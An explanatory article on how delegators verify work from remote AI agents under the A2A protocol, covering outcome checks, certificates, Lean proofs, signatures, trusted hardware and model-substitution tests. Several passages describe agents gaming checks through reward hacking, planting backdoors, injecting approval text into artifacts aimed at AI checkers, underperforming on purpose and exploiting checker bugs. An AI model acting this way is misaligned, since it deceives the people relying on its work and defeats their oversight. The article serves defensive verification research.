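# Checking the Work of Remote AI Agents When Only the Results Can Be Seen

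## What the delegator sees and what stays hidden

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that does a job in many steps by searching, running code, calling other software and deciding what to do next. Companies now run such agents as services, and a person or another AI agent can give one a job over the internet. Whoever gives out the job is the delegator. The agent that takes it on is a remote agent, and the company or person that operates the agent and answers for it is the vendor. The agent returns an artifact, such as a report, a code patch or a data set. The process, meaning everything the agent did to produce the artifact, stays on the vendor's side.

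The delegator must still decide whether to accept the artifact. It can use outcome checks, which are based on the artifact and the state of the world afterwards, without any record of the process. Examples include running a test suite on a patch and looking up a report's figures in a public register. These checks compare the artifact with a specification of what the job requires, and much of the difficulty comes from incomplete specifications.

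### One job, from request to delivery

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for handing jobs to agents that other companies run. Google published it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), reports that version 1.0 was frozen on March 12, 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes it as the first stable version. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), reports more than 150 organizations supporting the protocol and production use in supply chains and financial services.

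The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 1.0.0, which defines the protocol, includes an example in which a delegator wants a first-quarter sales report. Before sending anything, the delegator's software would normally read the remote agent's card. This machine-readable file, written entirely by the vendor and usually kept at a fixed address on its site, names the agent, lists its skills and explains how to connect and log in. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference to the protocol's objects, describes a skill as something "the agent is likely to succeed at", but the skill entry has no field for a measured success rate. The vendor can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare points out that trusting the organization behind the signature is a separate decision.

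The delegator then sends a message asking the agent to generate the report, noting that this usually takes a while, and requesting a notice when it is ready. The vendor's server opens a task, gives it an identifier and replies at 11:00 that the task is "submitted". At 18:30 a second notice arrives with the state "completed", and the delegator can now fetch the task along with its artifact. The delegator receives only the two status updates and the artifact from seven and a half hours of work.

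Before the task ends, the agent can report that it is working, attach short progress messages or stream the artifact in pieces. It can also pause the task when it needs more input or a permission. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and a separate value covers tasks in an unknown state. "Completed" is supposed to mean that the task finished successfully, but the remote agent's side sets that state, so it is only the vendor's claim. "Rejected" means that the agent declined the job, and the protocol has no state for a delegator that declines the result. A finished task cannot restart, according to *Life of a Task*, a page of the A2A documentation, so a delegator that finds a mistake has to open a new task and refer back to the old one.

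The artifact has an identifier, one or more parts (text, a file, a link or structured data) and, optionally, a name, a description, metadata and extensions. None of these fields is specifically for evidence that the content is right. Vendors can add such evidence but don't have to. One sample extension attaches to each artifact the sources used, the date of access and the supporting passage. Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company that would choose A2A again, wrote in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry enough provenance for a second person to check an answer.

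### What the protocol keeps private, and why

The principle of "opaque execution" lets agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". In Ghumare's summary, the delegator does not get the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Even the record of the conversation can be incomplete, because the remote agent determines which messages stay in the task's history. The delegator also sees none of the calls the agent may make to databases and other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a companion standard for connecting agents to software. The agent may also pass part of the job to a third company's agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand out work, notes that the agent in the middle may not wish to reveal its supplier to its client.

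The delegator can see a little of the work in progress when an agent pauses to ask for a credential, or for a human's approval before a destructive action. But the agent chooses when to ask, and it may have other ways of getting the credential or approval.

Vendors have commercial reasons for the secrecy. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists protecting intellectual property and private data among the protocol's benefits. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent's intermediate findings can be trade secrets, that data protection law may forbid sharing them, and that attackers can exploit exposed internal states. Interoperability is a more technical reason. If two agents need to agree only on cards, tasks, messages and artifacts, a delegator can use agents built on different software, and a vendor can rebuild its agent without breaking anyone's connection. This also lets a vendor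 change the underlying model between two jobs, and the card has no dedicated field that would show the change.

The protocol permits secrecy but does not require it, so a large customer could still require access to logs in its contract. A small customer, or an agent that has just picked the vendor from a directory, will usually have to work with only the results it receives.

### Three kinds of failure

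The simplest kind of failure is an error in the sales report itself, such as one that records March revenue under April or leaves out a region. Outcome checks exist mainly to catch such errors, and a delegator with access to the ledger can find them without knowing how the agent worked.

The agent can also produce a correct artifact by improper means. For example, it might have found the figures by opening a payroll folder unrelated to the job or by using a password left over from another customer's work. The report could still be byte-for-byte identical to one produced honestly, so the delegator could not detect the misconduct by inspecting it.

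The job may also have caused harm outside the artifact. For example, the agent may have uploaded the customer list to an outside service to draw its charts, or deleted last year's tables to make room. A change or disclosure that was not part of the job is a side effect. Some side effects can be noticed afterwards, since somebody will miss the deleted tables, but a copied list may leave no trace that the delegator can access.

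These failures can occur separately or together, and a hostile agent can exploit each. The threats that Tomašev and colleagues list for a malicious remote agent include stealing the data supplied for the job, gaining unauthorized access, returning subtly corrupted data, and planting a backdoor. An agent that plants a backdoor does the job properly but hides a weakness in the artifact for later use. Whether a patch with a backdoor counts as a wrong artifact depends on the specification, since the patch meets one that asks only for the new feature to work.

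### Agents that err and agents that aim at the check

An agent that makes honest mistakes will make them regardless of how its work is checked. If the delegator verifies only the report's totals, some of those mistakes will show up in the totals, and the delegator will find them. An agent that is trying to pass the check will make sure the totals add up, if necessary by changing a line that nobody reads, so its remaining errors will be in the parts the delegator doesn't check.

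This can happen without malice. Tomašev and colleagues point to reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits loopholes in the measure of success its designers gave it. An agent trained by passing tests may have learned to pass tests rather than to do the work well. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues judged that most agents arguably had no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. They also cited controlled experiments in which leading models underperformed on purpose or recognized that they were being evaluated. They expect conditions to change as agents come to act for many parties whose objectives the delegator does not know.

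A hostile agent can also attack the checker. If the checker is another AI model, the agent may put text in the artifact that the model treats as an instruction to approve it, which is known as prompt injection.

The delegator can seldom tell from one bad artifact whether the agent is incompetent or malicious. Tomašev and colleagues make the general point that opacity hides this difference. A long run of artifacts provides more evidence, because errors that cluster in the parts the delegator doesn't usually check are suspicious, but the delegator has to check those parts occasionally to notice the pattern.

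### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can fail by accepting a wrong artifact (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection). How often each happens depends on the check and on the mix of artifacts the vendor sends.

Suppose a vendor delivers 1,000 artifacts and 80% of them are correct. The delegator's check passes 95% of correct artifacts and 30% of wrong ones, so it passes 760 of the 800 correct artifacts and 60 of the 200 wrong ones. The delegator accepts 820 artifacts, about 93% of which are correct, and rejects 180, of which 40 were correct.

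In general, if *r* is the share of the vendor's artifacts that are right, *s* the share of right ones that pass and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass, then

share of accepted artifacts that are right = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

With the same check and different vendors, the results move a good deal:

| Vendor's error rate | Accepted artifacts that are right | Rejected artifacts that were right |
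|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 58% |
| 10% | 97% | 39% |
| 20% | 93% | 22% |
| 40% | 83% | 10% |
| 60% | 68% | 5% |

So how far a delegator can trust a check result depends on the vendor. More than half of the rejections for the best vendor in the table are mistakes, so a delegator that automatically sends rejected work back will spend much of its effort redoing good work. About a third of the work it accepts from the worst vendor is wrong.

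Small error rates also add up. If a project depends on ten accepted artifacts, each with a 93% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 48%.

The delegator can raise the share of accepted artifacts that are right by lowering *f*, the rate at which wrong artifacts pass the check. With the 80% vendor, cutting *f* from 30% to 10% would raise that share to 97%, whereas never rejecting a right artifact would leave it at 93%. But an agent that aims to pass the check pushes *f* up. Once wrong artifacts pass as often as right ones, at 95%, the share falls to 80%, the same as with no check. If every wrong artifact passes, it drops to 79%, because the check still rejects some right ones.

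The delegator seldom knows the vendor's error rate, but it can estimate it from the share of artifacts that pass if it knows how often the check passes right and wrong artifacts. Here the check passes 95% of right artifacts, 30% of wrong ones and 82% overall, so the share of right artifacts is (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 80%. The 30% is the weak point because measuring it requires wrong artifacts that resemble the ones this vendor will send, and mistakes the delegator plants itself may be easier to catch.

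### Choosing the job to fit the check

The discussion so far takes the job as given. Tomašev and colleagues, in a design proposal rather than an experiment, ask which jobs a delegator should hand out at all, and on what terms. Two of the properties they use to sort jobs matter most here.

Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check the outcome. A computer-checkable mathematical proof ranks high, so a delegator can accept one from a stranger. Open-ended research ranks low, so the delegator needs either a vendor it already trusts or expensive human review. Reversibility is how fully someone can undo the effects. A delegator can discard a draft email but can't easily undo a sent email, a financial trade or a deleted database. An easily verified outcome isn't necessarily reversible. For example, anyone can verify in seconds that a payment went to the wrong account, but the money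 may already be gone.

They derive a rule from verifiability that they call contract-first decomposition, under which a delegator hands out a job only if its outcome can be checked precisely. Otherwise, the delegator keeps splitting the job until somebody can check each piece. Good engineers already do something close to this with software. The rule seems less promising for a job like advising whether to enter a new market, where the advice can be bad even if every figure is right.

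For the check itself they distinguish four kinds of verification:

- **Direct inspection.** The delegator examines the outcome itself, for instance by running tests on code. It needs the skill, the tools and the access to do so.
- **A trusted third party.** An auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel judges the work. The delegator now has to trust the auditor.
- **Cryptographic proof.** The remote agent supplies a mathematical proof that a particular program, run on a particular input, gave this output. The proof can keep the underlying data secret. It does not establish that the program was the right one for the job.
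- **Consensus among agents.** Several agents work out the answer, and those that agree with the majority get the reward. This relies on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to converge on, and it fails when most of them make the same mistake.

The authors concede that verification can fail and that some errors surface long after the task is closed, so they add a financial safeguard. The vendor puts down a deposit before starting. The work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and posts a matching deposit, in which case a panel of human experts or AI agents may have to decide who loses the money. A2A 1.0 leaves payment to separate protocols, so any such arrangement would have to run alongside it. It would also suit some jobs much better than others, because a deposit can pay for a new sales report but can't undo the leak of a customer list.

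## Results delivered with evidence of their own correctness

For some jobs, confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it, so the delegator can reduce false acceptance to almost zero no matter how the remote agent behaves. For others, the vendor can make the answer easy to confirm by sending extra data with it.

### Why checking can cost less than doing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes more work than checking them. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order will fail with 22 of them, from 2 to 79, before reaching 83, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. This gap in effort widens quickly as the numbers grow, and RSA encryption depends on it. A delegator can accept the factors from a stranger because the check doesn't depend on who supplied them.

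Multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, is a less obvious case. It might seem that the only way to check the product is to compute it again, but in 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test. Suppose the delegator sends out matrices *A* and *B* and gets back *C*, which should be their product. The agent has made one mistake, since the bottom right entry of *C* should be 50:

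```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The delegator makes up a short column of numbers, *r*, by tossing a coin for each entry to choose 0 or 1. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the outcome with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two always agree. Here there are four possible columns:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Mistake |
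|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

Each trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Let *D* be the true product minus *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. Row *i* of *Dr* equals that entry times *r<sub>j</sub>*, plus a sum that doesn't involve *r<sub>j</sub>*. Once coin flips have set the other entries of *r*, at most one of the two values of *r<sub>j</sub>* can make the total zero and hide the mistake. The probability that 20 independent trials all miss it is therefore at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

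Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One trial takes at most three million, so 20 trials require about 6% of the work of the original job. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, they require 0.6%.

The bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one a hostile agent designed to pass, as long as the agent can't predict the coin tosses. The delegator should therefore toss the coins after *C* arrives. With the ordinary check described earlier, about a third of the work accepted from a vendor with a 60% error rate was wrong. With 20 trials of Freivalds' test, fewer than two in a million accepted results would be wrong.

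### Answers that come with a certificate

Freivalds' test needs only the answer from the vendor. Checking many other jobs requires a certificate, which is extra data that lets anyone confirm the result with less computation than redoing the work. For every input *x*, a certifying algorithm returns an answer *y* and a certificate *w*. A separate, simple program called the checker reads all three and accepts only if *w* shows that *y* is a correct answer for *x*. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer set out the theory in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011).

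Suppose a delegator has a list of pairs of people who can't work together and wants to know whether two shifts can keep every pair apart. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the two shift lists, and the checker confirms that each pair is split between them. If the answer is no, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom conflicts with the next. Neighbors in the ring must work different shifts, so the shifts have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number. The ring may contain only five names out of 10,000, so a person could check it by hand.

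A certificate can also show that an answer is the best possible. If a vendor reports that a road network can carry at most 40 tons of goods a day to a port, it can send a plan that delivers 40 tons a day, along with a list of roads whose combined capacity is 40 tons a day. Every route to the port must use at least one of these roads, so no plan can deliver more.

Some questions have a known short certificate for only one of their answers. A vendor who claims that a van can visit 200 addresses in under 500 kilometers can prove it by supplying the route. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for every map to prove that no such route exists.

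The checker is usually much simpler than the program that found the answer, so the delegator can inspect it closely or write its own. The delegator can keep using the same checker even if the vendor changes its model, tools or whole method. The checker will reject a correct answer if its certificate is faulty, but the vendor has a strong incentive to avoid this.

### Code with a proof attached

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied this idea to programs from strangers. An early application, by Necula and Peter Lee, was packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and pick out network messages. A faulty one could crash the whole machine. In the terms used here, the procedure has five steps:

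1. The delegator publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The vendor writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The delegator's software goes through the program it has received, instruction by instruction, and derives a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A proof checker, also on the delegator's side, confirms that every step of the vendor's proof follows from the rules of logic and that the proof ends in that formula.
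5. The delegator runs the program without having to watch for violations of the policy.

The third step prevents the vendor from sending a valid proof about some other program. If anyone alters the program in transit, the formula will normally change and the proof will no longer match it. If the proof does match, the altered program still obeys the policy.

The vendor does most of the work, because finding a proof is hard and checking one is routine. The delegator has to trust its own checking software, but not the vendor, the vendor's tools or whoever wrote the code. It also has to choose the right policy, because a program proved to stay within its permitted memory can still get the payroll wrong.

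A certificate differs in kind from a remote agent's assurance that it has double-checked everything. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's work verifiable only when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm its success, its compliance with rules, and its important side effects. A certificate of correctness covers only success.

### Machine-checked mathematics

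Mathematics is now the strongest case for accepting work from an agent nobody has watched. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". A proof is just as good if the agent guessed it, copied it or found it by accident. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met.

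Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, records how quickly AI has improved at formalizing mathematics. In May 2026, a Meta paper that claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into checkable form was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines that a swarm of agents had written in 11 days, and experts concluded that it worked. By November, the same job took 30 hours. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors that human readers had missed in 47 published papers.

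When OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, outside mathematicians were in roughly the position of a delegator. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, so readers had only the result for most of the papers. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Quanta Magazine reports Lean code for about a third of the results.

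OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken the argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction from it. None of the three had Lean code. Three cases are too few to compare error rates, but a wrong sign in a proof is the kind of error that a kernel rejects. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that in an earlier, smaller release in August, all ten results came with a Lean certificate.

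Having Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked, though. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with such code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. The Lean check therefore does not confirm the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A delegator that looked only for a Lean file and a successful check would have wrongly concluded that the kernel had confirmed all of these roughly 38 theorems.

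Checking also takes equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code from an AI could in principle delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he could confirm that the proof compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof still takes far fewer resources than proving the theorem, but many delegators don't have a machine like that, and a delegator that borrows the vendor's computer to check the vendor's work has to trust that computer too.

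The kernel can also have bugs. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that would have let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. It was discovered through Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted but invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report.

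One defense is to run several checkers written by different people. Slides from Lean (2026) list at least four and note that disagreements between two checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. One of the alternatives, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but according to the release notes, a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. An honest agent is very unlikely to hit two such bugs by accident, but an agent searching for anything the checkers will accept might find them. The delegator should therefore keep its checkers up to date and treat a surprising result with some suspicion.

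### Software that arrives with proofs

Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI has quickly changed this. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and also found long-hidden bugs. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but nobody needs to read them if a sound checker has verified them.

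These projects show a delegator what AI can do, but not how often it succeeds. Benchmarks measure that, and several of them use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can add an "ensures" clause, which states a property the program's output must have, and the verifier tries to prove that the output will always have it. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs with some of their proof steps removed. When it was released, the best model restored enough steps for 68% of the programs to verify, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7% with an agent that revises its work in response to the verifier's error messages.

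Writing both the program and the proof is harder than writing the proof alone. Breen and colleagues gave their agent 250 competition problems, each with a formal specification already written. It produced a verified program for 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt. The agent's success rate fell from 75% on easy problems to 28% on hard ones. When an attempt fails, the delegator gets no valid proof and so knows not to accept the result.

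Breen and colleagues then ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's own tests. Only 38 of 127 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications required correct output but did not cover speed, and the agent had tended to write programs that were easy to verify but slow. Dafny's translation into Python also slows programs down, so the agent's choices don't account for every failure.

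The results look worse when the agent writes the specification too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) first reproduced an earlier system for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. On a set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but that figure is not the rate of correct programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no "ensures" clause, so the verifier had confirmed basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about whether its output was right. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separately defined specification. The instructions for the earlier system had never asked for such clauses.

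Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any component whose promise doesn't refer to the specification. On one benchmark it delivered 1,080 fully verified programs, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. A delegator that accepted every fully verified program would have accepted all of these, though some of the failures may come from the translation into another language, from time limits or from the tests themselves.

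The two sets of results come from different tasks and tools, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the delegator should care a great deal about who wrote the specification. In Breen and colleagues' work, the specifications existed before the agent started, and reviewers had corrected 14 of the 250. The system also rejected any solution that dropped part of the specification or told Dafny to assume a fact without proving it.

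### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a delegator asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the formal specification requires only that the result be zero or more, and the program always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7. The program meets this specification, so its proof is valid. The verifier accepts the proof, and a better verifier would accept it too.

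Some mistakes in stating a theorem are easy to detect because they make the statement false, so no proof of it will compile. Buzzard shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The dangerous mistakes make the statement weaker but leave it true. A version limited to exponents divisible by four would look much the same at a glance, and its proof would be short, because Fermat proved that case.

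Reading the statement carefully is the obvious remedy, and an expert can usually do it when the statement is short. Others take much more work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's human-checked library doesn't yet contain. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and in November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those for the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's work. The proof is good evidence for the statement because mathematicians already believed the classification, and a mistake in a definition would probably have made the statement false.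 A delegator ordering a new program has no established result to compare it with.

A sensible specification can leave out something that everyone takes for granted. Lorica (2026) explains in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that the central property in the Lean compression project is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that returned every file unchanged would also have that property. The project rules out such a program because it implements an established format, but an agent that had to satisfy only the one property could submit one and pass.

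The delegator can protect itself by fixing the specification before it hands out the job and rejecting a proof of any other specification. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, a team reviews and approves what the software should do, an agent writes the code with a proof, and the reviewers then read a short receipt instead of every line. This can still leave people with a lot of work. Google DeepMind's agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal in four weeks, compared with 26,000 lines written by people, according to AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026). Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specifying. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the benchmark results also suggest this.

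The delegator can also test the specification itself. One way is to turn the promise about the output into a small program and check that it accepts outputs known to be right and rejects outputs known to be wrong. For the largest-number job, the delegator would offer 0 as the answer for 5, 3, 7, and the weak specification would accept it. Vempaty and colleagues applied a set of checks that includes this one to 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and hidden tests. Only 535, or 41%, passed. Most of the rest probably worked, but their certificates were too weak to show it. The method finds only the gaps that the examples expose, and no checker can compare a formal statement with an intention that nobody has written down.

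### Jobs with no known certificate

A market analysis has no certificate of this kind. Its conclusion depends on facts about the world, which a proof can only assume. An agent could prove that its revenue forecast follows from a growth rate of 6%, but not that the market will grow by 6%. Claims of absence are especially hard to check. "No competitor offers this product in Poland" may rest on a thorough search or on no search at all, and the delegator could not tell which without another search.

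Design work usually lacks a certificate for a different reason. An engineer can check a bridge design against the loads it has to carry, but the standard for a logo is the preference of the person who asked for it. Tomašev and colleagues list subjectivity as a property separate from verifiability. A job like designing a compelling logo needs a person to say what they value and give several rounds of feedback.

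Parts of these jobs can still come with evidence. A vendor can send the spreadsheet behind a forecast so that the delegator can recompute it, and can show that the regional figures in a sales report add up to the total. But the vendor can't show this way that the ledger it started from was complete, and a proof of how the computation ran wouldn't show that either. Most everyday software could in principle come with a formal specification and a proof, but usually nobody has written the specification, and the vendor sends tests instead. Tests are weaker evidence because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

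## What signatures and attestations prove about an artifact

Anyone can check the factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, so it doesn't matter who sent them. Other evidence concerns an artifact's origin. One common form is an attestation, a signed statement about who or what produced the artifact, often backed by special hardware. A vendor can supply evidence of origin for any artifact, even one with no certificate of correctness, such as a market analysis, so a delegator may be tempted to treat it as evidence that the artifact is correct. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reviews common mechanisms and explains what each leaves open. For example, a signature can show which key signed a record, but not that the signer was honest.

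### A signature from the vendor's runtime

Suppose a vendor delivers the first-quarter sales report, and a month later the two sides disagree about which figures it contained. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe a design that could settle this. The vendor's runtime, the software that hosts the agent, does the signing, and the agent never holds the key:

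1. When the agent finishes, the runtime computes a hash of the report. This is a short string that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one character of the file.
2. The runtime puts the hash in a record with the vendor's name, the time, an expiry date and a random number for one-time use. It signs the record with the vendor's private key.
3. The delegator looks up the vendor's public key in a list it already trusts. It checks the signature and the expiry date, and confirms that it hasn't seen the random number before.
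4. The delegator hashes the file it received and compares the result with the hash in the record.

If everything matches, the vendor's runtime released exactly this file, and the vendor can't plausibly deny it later. This conclusion depends on the runtime signing only what it released, the key staying secret, and the list containing only genuine vendors.

Signing took only 0.17 milliseconds per output on a laptop. Liu and Yu also ran 30 small jobs through A2A, with a language model writing each answer. The jobs averaged 813 milliseconds with a record that both parties signed and 771 without any evidence. A simpler record was slower, at 826 milliseconds, so some of these differences are probably noise.

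Liu and Yu write that a signature "cannot establish that an output was benign". If a malicious web page tricks the agent into inflating one region's revenue, the runtime will sign the inflated report like any other. The signature also doesn't show how the vendor made the report. The vendor could add the model's name to the record, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

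### Attestation from trusted hardware

Special hardware can sign a statement that the vendor can't easily fake. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer, often called an enclave, that even the person running the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used Amazon's version to prove that a guardrail had run. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, responses or actions. Their procedure, known as remote attestation, works like this:

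1. The vendor takes an open-source program that contains the guardrail and handles all messages to and from the agent.
2. It loads the program into an enclave, and the platform records a measurement, which is a hash of the program.
3. It then loads its own agent, which stays private. The measurement doesn't cover the agent.
4. The program runs the agent under the guardrail. It then obtains a document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and response, signed with a key that the vendor can't reach.
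5. The delegator checks that the signature traces back to Amazon. It compares the measurement with one it has computed from the public code, and the hash with the request and response it has.

Jin and colleagues simulated a vendor that changed a line of the guardrail, altered the signed document or swapped the response, and the delegator's check detected every attempt. Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Each signed document took about 0.1 seconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to verify. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

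The paper warns against treating the result as proof of safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in the paper's test, and an attestation that it ran doesn't raise that rate. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest vendor can also test attacks on its own copy until one gets through. The private agent might interfere with the guardrail from inside the enclave if the program lets it run arbitrary commands. The agent's language model ran on another company's servers, so the attestation doesn't cover what happened there.

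The delegator also has to trust the hardware. Song lists the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through clues such as timing. In Amazon's case, the delegator has to trust a cloud provider as well as a chip.

A vendor can also put the model inside the protected environment, and this slows it down less than the figures above might suggest. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% with a careful setup and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai.

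### When the vendor uses a cheaper model

Model substitution means serving a cheaper model than the one sold. The vendor might use a smaller model when demand is high, or store the right model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. It might do this for only a fraction of requests, which makes it harder to notice.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones in depth. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint that matches another model suggests substitution but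 doesn't prove it, and a lower score can have other causes. Most of these services have anonymous operators, so the failure rate probably doesn't apply to established vendors.

One of the better recent tests on outputs alone is API-TAIL, from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*. It measures how surprising each returned text would be if the advertised model had written it. The tester needs a copy of that model, and uses it to compute a score for each response:

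*z* = Σ(*s<sub>t</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) / √(Σ*σ<sub>t</sub>*²)

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* measures how unlikely the word (or piece of a word) at position *t* is under the model, on a logarithmic scale. *H<sub>t</sub>* is the average value the model would give at that position, and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² is the variance. If the advertised model wrote the text, *z* should usually be near zero. Honest vendors use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, so the test first finds the temperature that best centers the scores for the whole batch. It then raises an alarm if more responses still score above 3 than honest settings would produce.

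Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was never above 7%. The table gives the chance of catching a vendor that sells Qwen3.8-27B but uses something else for a share of 200 ordinary requests:

| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
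| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

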